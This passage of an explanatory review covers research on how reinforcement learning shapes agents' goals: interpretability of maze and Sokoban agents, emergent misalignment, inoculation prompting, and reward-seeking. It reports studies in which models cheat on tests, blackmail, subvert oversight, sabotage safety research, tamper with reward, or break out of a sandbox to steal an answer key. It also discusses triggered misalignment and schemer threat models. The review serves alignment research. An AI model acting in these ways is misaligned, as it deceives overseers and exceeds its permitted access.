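| Can an edit at least halve how often the agent gets the cheese, without greatly reducing how often it reaches the corner? | 85%, 90%, 92% | Probably. One edit cut the median probability of choosing the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 |
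| Can editing at most 0.01% of activations send the agent to a range of places in three quarters of mazes? | 1%, 10%, 15%, 35%, 40% | Not reported in this form |
| Does the agent plan towards a single goal? | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 80% | The group concluded that it has several |

Readers were fairly good at predicting the behaviour. Several expected the agent to head for the top right and turn aside for cheese if it was close enough, though one of them had already discussed the results with the group. They disagreed much more about what was happening inside the network. None of them based a forecast on the network's activations, so their successes are evidence for the value of reasoning from the reward, the levels and the architecture, rather than for the value of interpretability.

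The exercise was less rigorous than it could have been. The group didn't answer every question, and Turner had included some only to disguise what the group had found. Other questions were about what the group would conclude, so readers had to predict partly how the researchers would judge the evidence. One reader declined to give a number for these and wrote "conclude what you want". Another was 75 per cent confident that the group couldn't easily send the agent to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes even a third of the time. If Turner's rough estimates apply to such mazes, this reader was wrong about the top left but correct about the bottom right.

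Turner had a hunch that moving the high value in channel 55 would move the mouse, but he tried it before recording a prediction, so there is no forecast to compare with the most striking result. One reader suggested writing down the assumptions behind each forecast, because otherwise a forecaster can explain away a mistake and keep the theory that led to it.

### A belief about the cheese or a wish to reach it?

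A commenter on the group's forum post asked why Turner described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. If so, editing the channel gives the agent a false belief and leaves its goal unchanged. Turner replied that by "motivation" he means whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a place that depends on where the cheese is, which includes the channel. He added that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that don't look like motivation. The commenter accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more intelligent agent with complicated plans, and Turner shared that doubt.

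The existing evidence mostly suggests that the edit that cut the probability of choosing the cheese to 0.03 changed the agent's belief about where the cheese was, rather than its desire for cheese. The edit used a "cheese vector", which is the difference between the network's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese and without it. The researchers subtracted this vector from the activations at every later step. If the vector represented a general desire for cheese, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more, but adding it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was in the same place or close to it. Both results make sense if subtracting the vector removes the cheese from one place in the network's representation of the maze.

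Another commenter suggested repeating the subtraction at different layers. Subtracting the cheese from the input image deletes it from the picture, and subtraction should have the same effect at later layers where the network is still interpreting the image. The layer where subtraction stops working would then show where the agent has started to plan.

In the original maze, the agent has only one use for the cheese's position, so a false belief about where the cheese is and a new destination produce the same movement. To separate belief from goal more directly, researchers could train an agent to approach the cheese when the walls are blue and avoid it when they are red, and then edit a channel so that it marks an empty square. The agent should approach that square in blue mazes and avoid it in red ones if the channel encodes a belief about the cheese's position, but approach it in both if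 the channel encodes where the agent is trying to go.

In a follow-up to the maze work, researchers trained a smaller network on Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. They then put the keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key in 94 per cent of runs. When they subtracted 5.8 instead, it went for the red key in 52 per cent.

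None of the objects moved, and the agent could still find its way around, so this looks like a change of goal. But a false belief could also explain the switch to the green key. In a normal game, the activations in this layer rise each time the agent collects something. Adding a constant may therefore make the network respond as if it had already collected the blue key, and the green key is next in its usual order. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant favours the red key, and the researchers aren't sure of the reason.

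Only the first layer of the Heist network had channels that specialised in particular objects. The later image-processing layers had no equivalent of the cheese channels, because the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. The researchers say it is difficult to know in advance which constant will send the agent to which object. Setting the activations over part of the maze to zero had a more predictable effect, because the agent then stayed out of that area whichever object was there.

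### Reading a plan before the agent acts

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent must push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so a wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned the game without being given a model of its rules. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's activations as input, to predict where the agent would later go and which way it would push a box off each square. Taken together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

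The researchers then tested whether the agent used these plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, they altered the activations to represent the long route. When they changed the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials, and in similar levels it pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials, respectively.

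In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels of a similar network contain the plan, so a researcher can read it without probes. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will be pushed to the right. Some channels predict moves more than ten steps ahead. The network extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a plan runs into a wall, negative values spread back along the plan and erase its last few steps, so another route can emerge.

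This account led to successful predictions about unfamiliar situations. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but the researchers expected that strengthening the weights that extend plans would let it sustain longer ones. When they multiplied these weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level. They also found that the strength of a plan doesn't depend on its length, although the reward function penalised every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that plan connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this fact to make it take the longer of two routes, which nobody could have predicted from the reward function alone.

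Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and say it shows that such agents exist. The evidence that it plans is strong, but the experiments don't show whether it pursues the intended goal or a proxy. The plans show how the agent will get boxes onto targets, but not what it would pursue if, for example, the targets changed colour.

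Probes can also be misleading. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Edits based on a probe for the agent's own movement produced the desired action in 20.7 per cent of cases, compared with 53.2 per cent for direct edits to the network's channels. Like a policy, a probe can rely on a proxy, and it may fail in new levels for the same reason.

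Reading an agent's plan from its network gives only short-term forecasts, because the agent must already be in the new level and the network must have processed it. These forecasts could help a monitor stop the agent before it does something harmful, but they are less useful for deciding whether to deploy it.

### Prediction or explanation?

Researchers made a longer-term forecast with a policy simple enough to read in full. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method for training policies as decision trees, which choose an action by applying a series of tests to the agent's observations. In one experiment, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid, and the lava never moved either. The researchers could see from the tree that the policy would work in this grid but hadn't learned to reach the goal in general. When they moved the goal and the lava,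 the agent got stuck, as they expected.

They call this goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure. They used the tree to predict that the agent would fail, not that it would competently pursue something else.

Langosco and colleagues had already shown that agents like the maze agent misgeneralise before Mini and colleagues looked inside one for an explanation. The prediction with 82.4 per cent accuracy used the layout of the maze and a record of the agent's choices, but none of its activations. The activations did help to predict the effect of editing them. Those predictions were testable, and they failed for some parts of the maze, but most people who use an agent want to know what it will do without any edits.

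A better test would use an agent that nobody has observed outside its training levels. Two groups of forecasters would receive a description of its training, and one would also receive the network's weights. Both would predict the agent's choices in new mazes before anyone ran it there. If the group with the weights did better, the difference would show how much the weights add. Forecasts made with the weights would be most useful in situations too dangerous or too rare to try out, where nobody can collect the thousands of runs that the three-distance model needed.

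## Why can the same reward produce different language models?

The maze agents started with random weights, so everything they learned about cheese and corners came from the training levels. A language model has already learned a lot before reinforcement learning begins. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. During this pretraining, the model acquires concepts such as honesty and fraud, learns how people and fictional characters of many kinds behave, and picks up expectations about AI from what people have written about it. The developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers as a helpful assistant. Reinforcement learning often comes last.

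In the two-feature example, the agent came to follow whichever signal was stronger when the rewards arrived. In a language model, pretraining largely determines how strong each concept is, and the prompt affects which concepts are active. Suppose a model earns reward by getting a program to pass its tests without solving the problem. The reward might strengthen a narrow habit of exploiting weak tests, a tendency to do whatever the prompt allows, or a tendency to act like a dishonest AI. All three can earn the same training score, but they lead to very different behaviour outside programming.

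### Anthropic's cheating experiment

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom, who later copied the design at the UK AI Security Institute, describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). MacDiarmid's group gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents (invented articles and blog posts). They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the cheats worked.

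The reward depended only on passing the programming tests, but the models that learned to cheat also behaved badly on unrelated tests. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), they reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to subvert human oversight, and some sabotaged AI safety research.

MacDiarmid's group then repeated the training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment on other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The group left the permission out of the prompts for those tests, so the models weren't simply following a different instruction. Anthropic has said that it has started using this method, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

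MacDiarmid's group suggests that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour. If the model cheats without permission, training strengthens the other bad behaviour too. Permission breaks this association, because an honest assistant might also cheat if the prompt allowed it.

Ordinary safety training after the cheating was less effective. It eliminated misalignment on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70 per cent remained on some tests where the model used tools to carry out tasks.

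### Repeating the experiment on open models

Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce these results with four openly available models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most training settings, even though the prompt also told them not to. But the misalignment spread much less. The most misaligned models in this condition had average misalignment rates of between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent across the tests.

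Most of the increase came from two scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In the other, a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. After learning about the cheats from documents, one run of the smallest model misbehaved in the trading scenario 65 per cent of the time. But a comparison model trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole increase.

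Inoculation showed no clear benefit in this replication, and the worst results in the two scenarios came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because the researchers trained only one small model, once with each prompt. They also penalised the model for departing from its original version, and later suspected that this penalty had limited the spread of misalignment. With so little misalignment to begin with, they would have struggled to detect a reduction.

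Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that correct solutions failed. They trained five models in each condition and measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, eight of them from an automated auditor that held conversations with the model. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models learned to cheat just as thoroughly, but their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

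Models trained from the same starting weights, with the same reward function and tasks, behaved differently outside those tasks because their training prompts differed by a sentence or two. The size of this effect evidently varies between models and training methods, and nobody has yet isolated the reasons.

### Changing the model's beliefs beforehand

Developers can't always control the prompts used in later training, so Jose and Stastny asked whether they could inoculate a model in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents, which presented cheating as useful because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The training worked by ordinary measures, in that the model spoke favourably of cheating when asked, defended this view in debates, and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did.

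They then gave this model the same reinforcement learning, without an inoculation prompt. The documents had made the problem worse, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five models that had cheated without the documents. The documents had also raised misalignment somewhat before any reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out.

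The models trained on documents also started cheating sooner, but Jose and Stastny argue that this doesn't explain the result. They say each run gets about the same amount of training in cheating, however early it starts. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so once every attempt cheats, none is better than the others and the updates almost stop.

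A second set of about 19,000 documents had the intended effect. These documents described models that cheat as favouring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. A model trained on them gave consequentialist reasons much more often after it learned to cheat. Without the documents, learning to cheat made no meaningful difference to how often the model gave such reasons.

Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily override one from pretraining. This is plausible, since they used about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) to counter associations formed over hundreds of billions or trillions. But they tested only one model and one set of tasks, and larger or more specific collections of documents might work. They also admit that their distinction is a simplification, because linking cheating with helpfulness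 is itself a new association. The model's stated opinion of cheating was a poor guide to how it would generalise, which makes prediction harder.

### How inoculation might work

Much of the other evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which researchers supply the answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. There is no reward and the model doesn't explore, so these experiments can't show what reinforcement learning will do. But they do show which solutions a pretrained network learns most readily, which is evidence about its inductive bias.

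Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them on other kinds of questions. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but often still answered in Spanish.

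They think this happens because the prompt makes Spanish answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Suppose, for example, that the log-odds of answering in Spanish are the sum of a general tendency and the effect of the prompt. If the model initially has a 1 per cent chance of answering in Spanish without the prompt, its general tendency starts at about −4.6. Training continues until the model answers in Spanish 99 per cent of the time on the training prompts, where the log-odds are about 4.6.

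| Chance of Spanish on training prompts before training | Chance of Spanish without the prompt after training |
|---|---|
| 1% (no inoculation prompt) | 99% |
| 50% (a moderately effective prompt) | 9% |
| 99% (a very effective prompt) | 1% |

Without an inoculation prompt, training has to raise the log-odds of the model's general tendency to produce Spanish by 9.2. With a prompt that already produces Spanish half the time, the log-odds need to rise by only 4.6. If training changes the general tendency and the response to the prompt equally fast, each contributes 2.3. With a very effective prompt, there is nothing left to learn. This is another case of gradient starvation, but here the researchers choose the feature that reduces learning of the other.

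The calculation suggests that a prompt should inoculate better if it elicits the behaviour more strongly before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in several supervised settings, including training on programming solutions that worked only on the visible test. They found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between how strongly a prompt elicited the unwanted behaviour and how well it inoculated. In a fifth case, the model hadn't learned to follow instructions, so none of the prompts elicited the behaviour. Elicitation strength therefore couldn't be used to choose between them, although some still inoculated the model.

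Wording can matter in ways the calculation doesn't capture. In a task where models learned to agree with users too readily, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" inoculated much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

### Narrow training with broad effects

Inoculation against broad misalignment is less straightforward than inoculation against Spanish, because the training answers don't contain the broad behaviour. In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's group named this emergent misalignment.

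In a control experiment, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the two cases differ in implied intent, though their text is nearly identical.

The training answers don't have to be harmful. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became misaligned. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues used 90 questions whose answers were each harmless on their own but matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples and asked for a distinctive answer format only in the 90. When a prompt asked for that format,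 the model behaved like Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn to write it and change nothing else, or its behaviour could change more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that these narrow and broad solutions correspond to distinct directions in the network's activations, and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. One likely reason is that pretraining has already produced a strong feature for something like malice, which by itself makes insecure code more likely, whereas the narrow solution also has to restrict the change to programming.

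*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides evidence for such a feature. It identifies a small set of directions that were present in a model before fine-tuning and were shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of cases. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also increased broad misalignment, which makes sense if a habit specific to one subject can no longer account for all the training answers.

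The diamond plan lacked measurements of this kind. The experiment shows that these directions can control broad misalignment, but calling them a persona is an interpretation that goes beyond this result.

### Misalignment behind a trigger

The same calculation predicts that an inoculated model will still speak Spanish if someone restores the training prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes this effect in reinforcement learning, where two models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time with the prompt and almost never without it.

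Dubiński and colleagues found that broad misalignment can also depend on whether a prompt contains some reminder of the harmful training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI models in several ways that developers might expect to prevent broad misalignment, then asked each model open questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a reminder.

| Supervised training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
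|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fish |
| Ordinary chat mixed with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the prompt resembles a coding task |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of ordinary chat | Near zero | 0.41% when the prompt resembles a coding task |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the prompt mentions preparing a class |

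The first three rows are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1, which was more susceptible to the teaching cue. The effect after 10,000 chat examples is tiny, but in the second row a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would miss a large problem. A model trained on insecure code also gave harmful answers on other subjects when the prompt looked like a coding task.

Ordinary examples teach a model not to misbehave in ordinary contexts, so the context of the harmful examples becomes the best predictor of when it should misbehave. But the contrast between good and bad examples can't be the whole explanation. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes models trained only on harmful examples, all with a trigger in the prompt. Their misalignment also appeared mostly when the trigger was present.

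Inoculation can make a model misbehave more often under some prompts than it would have without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the training prompts. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a prompt asked for the distinctive format. With inoculation, it almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly 100 per cent of the time when they restored the inoculation prompt. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona at a substantial rate. Results differed widely between random seeds, and with another inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona.

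These results don't necessarily apply to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning first. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions in supervised training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they restored the prompt, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers to the open questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. When they used DeepSeek-V3.1 instead, including the reasoning lowered the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. Cheating on a test may also be less strongly associated with evil than Hitler is, which would make it easier to inoculate against.

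Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that some of inoculation's apparent success comes merely from changing the prompt between training and testing. Any prompt that appears throughout training can become a cue, so removing it may weaken whatever the model learned. Two controls suggest that the prompt's content also matters. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than instructions to cheat. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about writing code didn't inoculate against emergent misalignment unless it mentioned that the code contained errors.

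### Characters or cues?

The most popular explanation treats the assistant as a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who secretly writes insecure code is probably malicious in other ways too, whereas someone who writes it for a security class probably isn't. Similarly, cheating is weaker evidence of a bad character when the model has permission to cheat.

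This account explains why framing matters when the answers stay the same, and how training on a list of harmless biographical facts can lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona. Some of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of OpenAI's o3-mini rewarded for insecure code or incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. The models rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned another persona, such as a "bad boy", on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

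A rival explanation is that the model learns which features of a prompt go with which behaviour, without any change in an overall character. The two accounts predict different effects when a prompt has the opposite meaning. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character should make the Hitler persona less likely if the model infers a character from what the prompt means, but more likely if it has learned to respond to particular words. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction made the persona more likely. But cues alone don't explain why the trigger changes such a broad range of behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues combine the two accounts by suggesting that models learn "conditional personas", so that a cue can switch the whole character.

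*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If training only moves the Assistant towards a darker character, the model should still play a saint or a villain as well as before. If training has also weakened that ability, those roles should become more alike. To test this, the researchers compare models' questionnaire answers in various roles before and after harmful fine-tuning, with harmless fine-tuning as a control.

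Anthropic's later work is harder to explain by a generally malicious character. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks where they knew cheating was possible. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. Before this training, it never made unauthorised attacks. But where there was no clear grader and misbehaving offered no high reward, the trained model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

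One could describe this model as a different character, a ruthless exam candidate, but the persona account might then fit any result. It can only make a prediction if researchers identify the character before the test. The account may also become less useful as models are trained with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer and more intensive training after pretraining will make models less like characters, and notes that the amount of such training increased substantially during 2025.

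### Did anyone predict these results?

Researchers mostly did not expect emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a survey of experts before publication found the result "highly unexpected". Richard Ngo's earlier remark that rewarding an agent for lying would make it less honest was right about the general direction, but it did not indicate that training on insecure code would lead a model to praise Nazis, or that a teaching context would largely prevent this. The persona selection model appeared a year or more after the first of these findings, so its fit with them is only weak evidence for it.

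Narrower predictions have been more accurate. Tan and colleagues tested the link between eliciting a behaviour and inoculating against it, and also tested prompts that could work only if the model knew an invented fact. They trained a model to answer in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations inoculated the model only after this training, as the researchers' explanation implied. Predicting the effect of such a prompt would therefore require knowing the model's earlier training.

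*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a test of another prediction, that the effects of fine-tuning should spread more widely if the model's behaviour in the training context is close to its default behaviour. The researchers first trained a model, under a prompt that gave it a role, to continue ordinary web text as it would without the role. They then trained a new behaviour under the same prompt and measured the gap between how strongly it appeared inside and outside the role. For cheating, the first step reduced this gap from 34.6 to 2.0 points when the role was a competitor and from 18.5 to −0.1 when it was a playful mentor. The gap fell in all nine combinations they tried. Measuring the distance between a role and the default before training could therefore help forecast how far a behaviour will spread, though the forecast would still need testing in reinforcement learning,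 where the model's own answers determine what it learns next.

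## Do language models trained by reinforcement come to seek reward itself?

An agent seeks reward in the strict sense only if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The Claude model that attacked other organisations' systems to steal a test's answer key took extreme steps to get a high score, but it didn't face that choice. Correct answers would both complete the task and earn reward, so the theft doesn't show which of the two the model would give up.

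Most specification gaming is ambiguous in this way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give the example of a model that always marks difficult unit tests to be skipped. This raises its score, but the model may do it out of habit, without thinking about reward. If so, it would probably behave normally in a setting without tests. A reward-seeking model would look for whatever determined its reward there, which might be something it had not encountered in training.

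### What "higher reward" can mean

Some models write in their reasoning that they want more reward, which looks like better evidence. Turner, who argued in 2022 that trained agents don't generally aim for reward, has since listed four ways to read a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X":

1. The model uses "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
2. It repeats a pattern from pretraining text, where AI systems reason about reward.
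3. It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
4. It values reward for its own sake.

Turner argued against the fourth reading in a 2022 essay. Any of the readings can lead a model to write the same sentence and take the same action, so he thinks a model's written reasoning can't show which one is correct. The readings imply different behaviour in other situations. For example, a model that wants reward only to stop its developers from changing its goals should lose interest in reward once they can no longer change them.

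Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that an agent would learn about reward too late for it to become a main goal, like the litter-collecting robot that had never based a decision on its reward button. He has withdrawn that argument because a language model already knows the concept of reward from pretraining. It can therefore think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can then strengthen those thoughts. The model may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and may apply it to itself. Turner still holds that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition produce reward seekers, and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals.

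He still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously, and he has specified what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system that meets three conditions:

- It chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse tasks.
- It acquired this tendency from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
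- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

The third condition makes the prediction narrower than the definition, since a model could reliably prefer reward to the task without tampering with anything. A second prediction, about the cause, would require evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on what the model has read about AI, such as a replication in a model trained without any text on the subject.

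In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers tried to lead a Claude model by stages from mild specification gaming, such as telling users what they want to hear, to tampering with its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model modified its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. That count may cover only part of the experiment, but tampering was clearly rare, and Turner takes this as support for his view. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so this evidence is dated.

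### Which motives does training select?

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to predict what will motivate trained AI systems. According to this model, a motive spreads during training if it causes actions that lead training to reinforce it. In a programming task, for example, a motive leads the AI to write certain code, the code passes the tests, and the grader gives a reward. Training then strengthens the motive, which influences the deployed AI and, through it, the world.

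*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes three families of motive that can each lead a model to do as well as possible in training. They differ in which part of the chain the model aims at. The last column below shows how we would expect a model with each kind of motive to behave on a programming task where the tests no longer decide the reward.

| Family | Aim | Likely behaviour when the tests stop mattering |
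|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Influence over the deployed model, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward | Look for whatever decides the reward now |
| Schemers | Something that this influence makes possible, such as long-term power | Do whatever best serves the long-term aim |
| Mixtures of narrower motives | Earlier links, such as passing tests or pleasing the user | Keep trying to pass the tests |

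Because all three can earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which motive a model learns. Mallen calls whatever decides this "implicit priors", which is close to what others call inductive bias. Fitness-seekers and schemers have one advantage, because a single goal that is useful in every task gets reinforced more often than a narrow one. But a schemer has to work out that earning reward serves its long-term goal. That extra reasoning never changes what it does in training, so it may disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. Inoculation prompting may help a well-intentioned model compete, because permission to cheat lets it earn nearly as much reward as the others.

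These considerations are reasonable, but nobody has measured how strong they are in a real model. Researchers can use them to decide which motives to test for, but not to estimate how likely each motive is.

A fitness-seeker might care about the total reward for the current episode, the return that follows its current action, or being deployed. Developers usually give language models a single reward at the end of an episode, so agents pursuing either of the first two goals would behave the same way. Their behaviour can differ when rewards arrive at several points in the episode. An agent that cares about deployment would accept a lower reward if this made its developers more likely to use it.

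Redwood Research suggests an "honest test" to expose models that seek immediate reward. Developers would give a model control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container, and truthfully tell it so. A model that sought only reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum. A model that sought deployment should refrain, since the developers might not deploy it if it took the reward. However, a model may not believe what the developers tell it. If they then trained it to pass such tests, it might learn to distrust these offers, or it might come to seek deployment instead of reward, which is harder to detect.

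In a later clarification, Mallen accepted a commenter's criticism that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection. A system that thinks about its own motives may change them, and Mallen says this could be the main influence on what AI systems want. Soares similarly questioned whether a diamond shard would survive reflection. Mallen also compares AI motives with human ones, many of which come from culture, and expects AI motives to change during deployment as systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other.

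### When a general motive outgrows local skills

A toy mathematical model makes the argument about generality more precise. Suppose that in a share p of its attempts at a task, a language model reasons about how to get reward, and that these attempts succeed with probability s. The others rely on skills specific to the task and succeed with probability l. The expected reward is then

R = p s + (1 − p) l

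If training follows the gradient of R, the log-odds of reasoning about reward change at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(s − l)

Reasoning about reward therefore becomes more common only while it works better than the local skill, and it grows very slowly when it is rare. Meanwhile, the local skill's log-odds of success also rise, at a rate proportional to (1 − p) l(1 − l). If l catches up with s before reasoning about reward becomes common, that reasoning loses its advantage.

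The number of tasks can change the outcome. Suppose that reasoning about reward in one task makes it equally more likely in all the others, while a local skill helps only with its own task. The general motive then receives a push from every task at once. As an example, let s stay at 80 per cent, let l start at 30 per cent in every task, and let p start at 1 per cent. With equal learning rates, the equations give these results by the time the local skills catch up:

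| Number of tasks | Share of attempts that reason about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 40 | 9% |
| 50 | Over 99% |

The change is abrupt because a fairly common habit grows much faster than a rare one. If p starts at 0.1 per cent instead, the threshold rises from about 45 tasks to about 440. Simulations of up to 10,000 tasks, with partial transfer and different starting points for each task, showed the same pattern. Reasoning about reward needed a wider variety of tasks to take over when it was rarer at the start.

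In CoinRun, adding variety to the training levels helped agents learn the intended goal because the coin was no longer always at the end of the level. But variety can't separate reward from intended behaviour as long as the grader rewards that behaviour. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that adding training situations gives the training process no way to penalise a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward.

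The model's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It puts every attempt into one of two classes and leaves out the downsides of longer reasoning. Some intended skills, such as arithmetic, also transfer widely, so generality alone doesn't favour reward-seeking. One commenter on the model adds that reward-seeking could help or hinder exploration. Thinking about the grader might help a language model discover better strategies, but motives suited to one task might make the best strategy for that task more obvious. Developers would have to measure how much each kind of reasoning transfers before they could use the model for a real forecast.

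### Models that reason about their graders

In March 2026, OpenAI published evidence that this kind of reasoning increases during training. The researchers studied its reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story in the prompt. In one scenario, the model has to give a safety board a copy of its survey answers. In its reasoning, it planned to choose the answers that would "maximize final reward".

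Metagaming increased in tests of both capability and alignment. o3 wrote that it was facing an alignment test in 20.6 per cent of such tests, up from 2 per cent, although this training included no alignment tasks. The model also searched more often for the program that would grade it. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming rose steadily in a scenario about falsifying logs while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

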